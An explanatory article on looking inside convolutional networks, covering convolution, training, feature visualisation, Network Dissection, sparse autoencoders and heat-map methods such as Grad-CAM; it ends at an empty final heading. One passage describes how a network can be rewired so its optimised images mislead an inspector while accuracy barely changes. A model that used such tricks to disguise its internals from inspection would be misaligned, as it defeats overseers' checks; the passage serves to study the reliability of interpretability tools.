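# Why look inside convolutional networks: monitoring training, improving models and diagnosing failures

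## What is a convolutional network, and what do its accuracy figures leave out?

A convolutional network is a computer program that recognises what is in an image by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, across it, layer after layer. It is a kind of artificial neural network, a program built from many simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. During training, the network learns its filters from a large collection of images that people have labelled, rather than having programmers write them. Developers then judge the network by its accuracy, the share of new images it labels correctly.

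An accuracy figure measures how often a network is right, but not what its filters respond to or why it mislabeled a particular photograph. Since about 2013, many researchers have therefore examined the filters and their responses directly, to understand what a network has learned, follow its training, improve its design and find out why it fails.

Convolutional networks are no longer the first choice for most work with images. *Image Classification with CNNs*, Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), dates their dominance to roughly 2012 to 2020, with transformers taking over from 2021. A transformer is a neural network, first built for language, in which every part of an image can draw on every other part, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) also describes transformers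 replacing convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a general-purpose vision model they built at Meta, a transformer with 7 billion weights. They then trained smaller networks, some of them convolutional, to imitate it for users with less computing power.

Convolutional networks remain common on small devices and in fields where labelled data is scarce. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, kept to standard convolutions for their real-time object detector because these run on phones and embedded chips without special code. They describe the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though this is a claim about their own product, and they acknowledge that transformers have narrowed the gap in accuracy. *X-Distill* (2026) names medical diagnostics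 and factory quality control as fields where large labelled collections are often missing and convolutional networks remain popular. For 3D medical scans, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025), in *MedNeXt-v2*, trained a range of networks from scratch on four datasets and scored how well the regions they marked overlapped with the reference outlines. Their own convolutional network averaged 88.0 out of 100, compared with 81.3 and 85.1 for two transformer-based networks. But *MedDINOv3* (2025) reports a pretrained transformer that beats nnU-Net, a long-established convolutional system, by 2.6 and 5.5 points on two organ benchmarks and matches it on two tumour benchmarks. Each team ran its own comparison and included its own model, so it is still disputed which type of network is better for medical imaging.

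### From pixels to feature maps

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, and a colour image as three grids, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. Convolution means placing the filter over one patch of the image, multiplying each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adding up the products, then repeating this at the next position. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map.

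The example below is small enough to work out by hand. The patch is six pixels square, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, and shows the top end of a bright vertical stripe. The filter has −1 down its left column and 1 down its right column, so it gives a large sum wherever the image is dark on the left and bright on the right.

```
patch           filter       feature map     after ReLU   after pooling

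0 0 0 0 0 0     -1  0  1      1  1 -1 -1     1 1 0 0      2 0
0 0 0 0 0 0     -1  0  1      2  2 -2 -2     2 2 0 0      3 0
0 0 1 1 0 0     -1  0  1      3  3 -3 -3     3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0                   3  3 -3 -3     3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
```

In the top left position, the filter covers only one bright pixel, which lies under a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. Two rows down, three bright pixels lie under the right-hand column, so the sum is 3. On the far side of the stripe, the bright pixels lie under the −1 column, so the sum drops to −3.

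The filter fits in four positions across and four down, so a 6 × 6 patch yields a 4 × 4 map. In general, an input of width W and a filter of width K give a map of width W − K + 1, unless the designer pads the edges with zeros to get a larger map. The filter's stride, the distance it moves each time, is one pixel here. A stride of 2 would skip every other position and leave a map of four numbers: 1, −1, 3 and −3.

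The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, stacked convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. Max pooling then divides the map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, which makes the output somewhat less sensitive to position. If the stripe moves one pixel to the left, the feature map changes but the pooled grid is still 2, 0, 3, 0. If it moves one pixel to the right, the response extends into the next block and the grid becomes 2, 2, 3, 3.

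Real filters work on all the grids of their input at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, a 5 × 5 filter on a colour image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus one constant called the bias, and turns a 32 × 32 image into a 28 × 28 feature map. Six filters make six feature maps, and the filters of the next layer slide across all six together. A filter with its feature map is called a unit, and the strength of its response to an input is called its activation. After the last convolution, fully connected layers combine all the activations into a score sₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

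### How training sets the weights

The weights start as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

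Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w, backpropagation computes the gradient ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would change if w rose slightly. The weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. According to course notes from Stanford, backpropagation can compute these gradients because every layer is a differentiable function of the layer before it.

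*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), the journal reprint of a 2012 paper, describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights, later called AlexNet. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million images in batches of 128, adjusting the weights after each batch. One full pass through the training images, called an epoch, took about 9,400 adjustments. They ran about 90 epochs in five to six days on two graphics cards.

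A network of that size can do well on its training images partly by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back a validation set, labelled images that play no part in the weight updates, and check the error on it during training. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, three times in all. They also used the validation set to choose several constants in the design. The final accuracy figure comes from a separate test set, whose labels competition organisers may keep secret.

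### A black box with every weight on view

The edge filter above is easy to read because its weights apply directly to pixels. The same is true of first-layer filters in a real network. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of theirs, which are recognisable as stripes of various widths and angles, and blobs of colour. Second-layer filters can't be read this way. Each one in their network is a block of 5 × 5 × 48 weights, 1,200 in all, and each weight multiplies the response of a first-layer filter at some small offset. A single weight might mean "add a little if there is a thin diagonal stripe two steps to the left". Nobody can combine 1,200 such instructions in their head and arrive at "text" or "dog face", and by the fifth layer the inputs to each sum are themselves the results of several rounds of these calculations.

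This is why people call the network a black box, although nothing in it is secret. Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code, and anyone with a trained network can print every weight. But people lack a way to turn those numbers into a description of what the network detects.

Very different networks can earn the same accuracy score. For example, two networks, A and B, might be trained to tell ferries from buses and tested on 1,000 photographs, half of each. In 950 of the photographs, the ferries are on water and the buses are on dry ground. The other 50 show 25 ferries in dry dock and 25 buses on a quay with the harbour filling the background. Network A has filters that respond to hulls, wheels and rows of windows, and it misclassifies 50 blurred or distant photographs, 25 from each class. Network B has learned to detect water. It labels any photograph with water in it a ferry and everything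 else a bus, so it misclassifies the 25 ferries in dry dock and the 25 buses on the quay. Both networks score 95% overall and 95% on each class. If a shipyard then used them to log ferries in dry dock, A would still be right about 95% of the time, but B would label every ferry a bus.

Water is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the network will be used. More test photographs from the same source would not expose it, because the ferries in those would be afloat too. Someone might find it by looking through B's mistakes, if the test set includes some dry docks and they notice what the mistakes have in common. Real networks also use shortcuts. In *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) mention one that predicted whether a face wore lipstick partly from the eyes, and they conclude that high accuracy on test images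 cannot ensure that a network has learned the right features.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

The problem became pressing in 2012, when a convolutional network won the main image-recognition competition by a wide margin. The competition used about a thousand categories from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. It measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the program's five highest-scoring guesses. Krizhevsky's winning team had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, though some accounts give the team's figure as 16.4%.

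The official ImageNet results list two entries by the team. The winning entry had an error of 15.3% and used extra training images, while the other had an error of 16.4% and used only the supplied images. The 15.3% comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, and the 16.4% from averaging five. One network alone had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, which would still have won comfortably. The organisers' analysis found the winner ahead in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

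The runner-up, a team mostly from the University of Tokyo, had combined several kinds of hand-designed image features. A well-known example of such a feature is the histogram of oriented gradients, which Li and colleagues describe. It divides a 320 × 240 image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and sorts the edges in each square by direction into nine bins, which produces 10,800 numbers for a classifier to use. We know what each number measures because a person decided it beforehand, but no one specified the winning network's features in this way.

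Some researchers had foreseen this and objected. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They reply that with enough data and computation, learning beats programming for complicated tasks. They were plainly right about performance, but their own paper rather supports the complaint about insight. They justify their design choices largely by the effect of each on the error rate. Damping a response when neighbouring feature maps are also active cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling blocks overlap cut it by another 0.3. Removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, which counts only the single best guess, by about 2 points. A designer can learn from such figures that a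 change helped, but has to guess why it helped and what to try next.

### What Zeiler and Fergus set out to do

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called the lack of understanding of how these networks work "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and warned that it reduces developing better models to trial and error. They wanted to see which input patterns excite any given feature map in any layer, at a time when most people looked only at the first layer. They also wanted to watch features evolve during training, diagnose problems with a model, and use what they saw in the network to choose a design. Their main tool projected activations back through the layers to the pixels, and they used it to alter the 2012 network and lower its error.

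The questions were still open five years later. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) found that many contributions to computer vision still used the networks as a black box. They asked what the filters had learned, and why some choices of layers, filters and pooling worked better than others. They noted that studies of working networks had so far produced little beyond visualisations.

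Success is easier to check for some of these aims than for others. A better design lowers the error, though the same effort spent on blind search might have lowered it as much. One can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected cue, for instance by painting tarmac over the water in network B's photographs and checking whether its answers change. Watching the features during training is useful if it reveals something that the validation error does not, or reveals it sooner. Pictures of what activates a feature map are harder to check, because a picture can look sensible to a person without being faithful, the field's term for reflecting what the network actually computes.

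## How can one see what the filters have learned?

Researchers find out what a unit has learned by looking for the inputs that activate it. The simplest way is to run thousands of photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate the unit most strongly. But a photograph of a dog on a lawn contains fur, eyes, a collar and grass, and the collection may not show which of these the unit detects. To narrow this down, researchers trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it, or generate a new image that strongly activates the unit. Because a large network has thousands of units, they have also written programs that choose a word to describe each one.

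### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus traced activations back to the pixels with a deconvolutional network, which runs the original network's operations in reverse. It needs no training because it reuses the original's filters. They passed an image through the original network, chose one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they worked down towards the pixels, unpooling, rectifying and filtering at each layer.

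Max pooling discards most of its input, so nobody can reverse it exactly. But the researchers had recorded where each maximum came from, in what they called switches, so they could put each value back there with zeros around it. They then applied ReLU, since activations in the original network are never negative. Finally, they used transposed filters, which spread each value over the patch that produced it, in proportion to the filter's weights. In code, this means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving again.

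For a single layer, we can follow the steps using the bright stripe from the earlier example, whose pooled grid was 2, 0, 3, 0. We keep the 3 and set the rest to zero. All four numbers in the block that was pooled to give this 3 were also 3, so the switch records the position of whichever one the program checked first, say the top left. We put the 3 back in that position, then multiply the edge filter by 3 and lay the result over the patch that produced the 3. In the two grids below, a dot stands for zero.

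```
unpooled map      projection to pixels

. . . .            .  .  .  .  .  .
. . . .            .  .  .  .  .  .
3 . . .           -3  .  3  .  .  .
. . . .           -3  .  3  .  .  .
                  -3  .  3  .  .  .
                   .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The projection is dark on the left and bright where the stripe begins. The second column of the stripe is missing because it lay outside the filter and did not contribute to this activation.

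Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units from layers 2 to 5 of their ImageNet network, found each unit's nine strongest activations across the validation images, and projected them one at a time. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Units in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Some units in layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and some in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

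For one unit in layer 5, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front. This example is the best argument for the method, because someone looking only at the patches would probably have missed the grass.

However, each projection uses the switches from a single photograph, so it always resembles a piece of that photograph, and some of its realistic look comes from the switches and not from what the filters have learned. As a check, the researchers covered the region shown in a projection with a grey square, and the unit's activation fell sharply. But nine strong activations are still little evidence of how a unit behaves on the many images that activate it weakly.

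### Building an image that excites a unit

Activation maximisation, which dates from 2009, does without a photograph. It starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds strongly. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. For a whole feature map, a(x) is usually the average activation over all positions. The search works like training, with backpropagation supplying the gradients, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change to raise this expression.

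In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called Inception-V1. They argue that an optimised image can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so photographs are a poor way to tell an eye detector from a face detector.

Without the regulariser, the method produces images full of noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit but are unrecognisable to a person. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to adjust. Very few combinations of them look like a photograph, and the objective alone does not favour those few. Many small changes that mean nothing to a viewer can add up to a very high activation. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to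 make a network misclassify them, but they say the patterns are not fully understood.

They trace part of the problem to strides and pooling. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. In two dimensions, some pixels lie under four filter positions and others under one. The gradient is therefore stronger at regular intervals, and following it produces a grid pattern in the image.

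One common regulariser, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1, so the optimisation avoids rapid alternation between pixels, but also some genuine edges. Another approach is to disturb the image before each optimisation step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by several pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%, so that a pattern survived only if it still activated the unit after such changes. Other researchers search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. These look the most like photographs, but it's hard to know which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

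Every legible optimised image reflects the choice of regulariser as well as the unit, and it may show only part of what the unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet unit, the optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and the set mostly shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

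### Letting a program name the unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of a human viewer. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, and image-level labels for textures and scenes. Their method treats each unit as a tool for outlining one of these concepts and measures how well it does so.

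For unit k, the program finds a cut-off Tₖ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the cut-off, which gives a mask M. If L is the region labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

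The intersection and union are both summed over the whole collection. The unit counts as a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and it is named after its highest-scoring concept.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels in total, 20,000 of which show dogs. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of the million, or 5,000 pixels. If 3,000 of those lie on dogs, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000 and the IoU is 0.14. If only 1,000 lie on dogs, the IoU is 1,000 / 24,000 = 0.042, and the unit still counts as a dog detector even though four-fifths of its mask lies outside the dogs.

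*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the low threshold, among other things, and points out that the original paper gives no reason for it. Even with this threshold, only a small fraction of units pass in ResNet, the network that scored best. The low threshold is partly justified because a mask of 5,000 pixels can't cover 20,000 pixels of dog, so even a flawless unit in the example would score only 0.25. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks but gives little support for the label on any particular unit.

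They also checked the program's labels with human raters. For AlexNet trained to recognise places, they used only units for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels for these units and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The labels agreed with what Zeiler and Fergus had seen, with colours and textures dominating the early layers and more objects and parts in the fifth.

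Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They treated the 256 activations at one position in AlexNet's fifth layer as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. They then rotated this space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. A rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it would classify images exactly as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do, which contradicted an earlier finding that the two were equally meaningful.

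Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has outlined in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for outlines by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the text fits the image. The method first uses CLIP to score how well each image in a collection fits each word in a vocabulary, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then records a unit's average activation on each image. Finally, it labels the unit with the word whose scores best match these activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. For example, a unit is labelled "nursery" if it responds to the same images that CLIP scores highly for that word.

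Each unit in a network's final layer stands for a known class, so the names a method gives these units can be checked. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of ResNet-50's final units correctly when choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. On a network trained to recognise places, it named 58% of the final units correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection using the same list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

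The results were weaker for hidden layers, which are the ones people need help with. Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and found a good match for 65.5% of them on average. The method ignores where in the image a unit responds, which makes simple local patterns harder to name. It also depends on CLIP, so Oikarinen and Weng do not expect it to work without changes on specialised material such as astronomical images.

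A label that fits a unit well does not show that the network uses the unit for that purpose. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection to Network Dissection and activation maximisation, because neither method shows whether removing a "dog" unit would affect how the network handles dogs. The same objection applies to CLIP-Dissect, which also works by matching activations.

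### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. In one demonstration, they took one unit of Inception-V1 that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. They then added a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is artificial. Activation maximisation starts from noise, so the classifier always classifies its images as artificial and the result is a doughnut, even though the new unit responds to feathers in every real photograph.

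They repeated this for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the wiring, they could make the *Mona Lisa* appear. A second trick made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy. This works because optimised images cause much higher activations than photographs do, so added filters can be inactive on every photograph but determine the resulting image during optimisation.

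A company could in principle use such tricks to deceive an inspector, but most networks have not been tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues devised a different test for these. If an optimised image of a class explains how the network recognises that class, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of the class do. They measured this similarity layer by layer in an unaltered Inception-V1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their similarity to photographs of the same class rose only in the last third.

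They also proved a limit on what maximisation can guarantee. Suppose you know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If you guess the halfway value for any new image, your error will be at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could share the same extremes and behave quite differently in between. The guarantee improves if you know the function is very simple, such as a straight line in one variable, which is completely determined by its two ends.

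The theorem describes the worst case, which may not apply to trained networks. It therefore matters how well people can use the pictures to predict how real units respond.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that optimised images isolate what causes a unit to activate. The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies of each, with a square patch hiding a different part in each copy. One patch was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

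People who saw no pictures of what the unit responds to were right 60% of the time. Participants shown optimised images were right about 67% of the time, and those shown ordinary photographs that activate the unit did about as well. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the paid participants, which suggests that carelessness did not cause the low scores. The optimised images carried some information, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer them to photographs.

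A larger experiment found that photographs are clearly better than optimised images at helping people predict what activates a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks, most of them convolutional. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. Optimised images helped less in every network tested with them. People could predict units in the newest networks no better than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made a practical difference.

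The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers then used photographs around the 99th percentile of activation, which are still far from typical. Performance fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. Knowing what activates a unit most therefore gave people a poor idea of its ordinary behaviour, much as the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues suggests.

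### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to interpret because they have no single meaning. Olah and colleagues describe one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A single label for this unit would be wrong much of the time, however good the labelling method.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of activations. In a layer with only two units, for example, cat faces might activate both units at strength 1, cars only the first, and trees only the second. The first unit then responds to both cat faces and cars, but the three concepts still have different directions in activation space: (1, 1) for cat faces, (1, 0) for cars and (0, 1) for trees.

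A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns the activations e into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W(e − b)), ê = Vz + b

Each column of V is a direction that may correspond to a concept. Training adjusts W, V and b to minimise ‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Some versions keep only the few largest numbers in z instead of using the second term.

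In the two-unit example, if every direction has length 1, the autoencoder can represent (1, 1) either as "cat" at strength 1.41 or as "car" and "tree" at strength 1 each, a total of 2. The penalty favours "cat" because its total is lower. This is correct for a photograph of a cat, but a car parked beside a tree also gives (1, 1), and the autoencoder would output "cat" there too. Such collisions should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of units, but the penalty is still based on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time, which can be wrong.

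Researchers developed the method on language models, and most of the recent work on images uses transformers. One exception is a 2024 study, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), that applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. So far, the detailed tests of whether people can understand the results come mainly from networks that aren't convolutional.

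*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to an image encoder, an image generator and a model that handles both images and text, and concluded that their features were valid and interpretable. People still have to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail when a feature does not correspond to one place in the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier advice to change a feature deliberately and observe the effect, as well as looking at images.

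In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked features against labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They describe several known faults of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, such as a striped belly into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly. It may also merge concepts that often occur together. A general feature may miss some cases that more specialised features cover.

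To test whether a feature tracks its concept, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change only one thing in a photograph, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted. A feature matched to "spotted breast" should then switch on. They tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on two transformer encoders. Larger dictionaries often matched the human labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. In one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, the response to edits peaked early as the dictionary grew and then dropped steeply, while the match with the labels kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. On the bird photographs, every autoencoder also recovered much less about the labelled attributes than simple classifiers trained directly on the encoder's output.

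Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, transformer encoder and dataset. The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations. One model then described small image patches in words, and a language model used those descriptions to guess what concept a feature stood for. From its guess, the language model predicted the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect.

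Low scores may partly reflect vague descriptions of the patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, and they checked their score against human judgement for only two features. They also compared it with six measures that other researchers use for sparse autoencoders and found no strong correlation with any of them. An autoencoder that looks good by one measure may therefore look poor by another, and researchers have not yet agreed on which measure to trust.

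## How can one see which parts of an image drove a decision?

Knowing what a unit responds to across many images doesn't explain why a network gave one photograph its label. Researchers investigate single decisions with heat maps, which score each part of an image by its influence on the output. They estimate this influence by covering part of the image and measuring how the output changes, by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or by dividing the class score among the pixels. Maps from different methods often disagree, and some look convincing but don't accurately show what influenced the network.

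### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised objects or guessed them from the surroundings. They used a technique known as occlusion: they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network on the altered image, and repeated this with the square in other positions. If p(x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class for the original image x, and xᵤ is the image with the square at position u, the drop p(x) − p(xᵤ) measures how much the covered part mattered.

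One of the photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. The ball was still visible, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". At most other positions of the square, the most probable label remained "Pomeranian".

They also tracked the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to each original photograph. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog. The final layers combine many feature maps, so even the most active one may have little to do with the answer.

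In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the activations changed consistently. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for covering random places. The network therefore seems to treat the left eye as the same part across dogs, though five photographs is a small sample. In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

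Occlusion is easy to understand and needs no access to the weights. But a dog with a grey square over its face is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop in the score may come from the square itself. A blurred patch might give a different map. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. In a photograph of two Pomeranians, covering one face may change the score little because the other is still visible.

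### How sensitive is the score to each pixel?

Backpropagation can also give the gradient of a class score s with respect to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this gradient to make a heat map for a single image. Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and the map shows the largest in absolute value:

M = max over colours of |∂s/∂x|

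Gradient methods produce the whole map in one backward pass through the network, whereas occlusion needs a new run for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues showed that gradient methods generalise the projections of Zeiler and Fergus.

The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss pixels that matter. Suppose a score depends on one pixel x through s = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and x is 2. The score is 1 and stays at 1 if the pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, so the gradient is zero. But setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the score to 0. A gradient map would show this pixel as irrelevant, even though the whole score depends on it.

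Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often black, to the real image. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full score. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient at the real image, takes less computation but still gives zero in this example.

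Gradient maps of real photographs tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights both animals for both labels. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where units respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still preserve information about position.

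The first step gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions in the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The second step adds up the weighted feature maps and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here is a small example with two feature maps of four positions each:

```
gradients for map 1     gradients for map 2

 0.8   0.4              -0.1  -0.3
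 0.6   0.2              -0.2  -0.4

average: 0.5            average: -0.25

map 1     map 2     weighted sum     after ReLU

4  0      0  0        2   0            2  0
0  0      0  4        0  -1            0  0
```

The two units respond equally strongly, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right. The first raises the class score and the second lowers it, so only the top left remains in the heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU to remove negative regions, which probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object. Reversing the signs of the gradients gives the map [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which marks the region that lowers the class score.

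The resulting map is coarse. For VGG-16, a widely used network with 16 layers of weights, it has 14 × 14 positions, each covering a block of 16 × 16 pixels when the map is enlarged to fit a 224-pixel image. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed both kinds of picture to 43 paid workers and asked which of two objects each picture depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing.

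Grad-CAM also located objects better than plain gradients. When the researchers drew a box around the largest highlighted region, the label or location was wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet validation images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradients. To check whether the maps were faithful, they compared them with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order of importance, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so Grad-CAM and occlusion maps often differ on which parts matter most.

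### Dividing the score among the pixels

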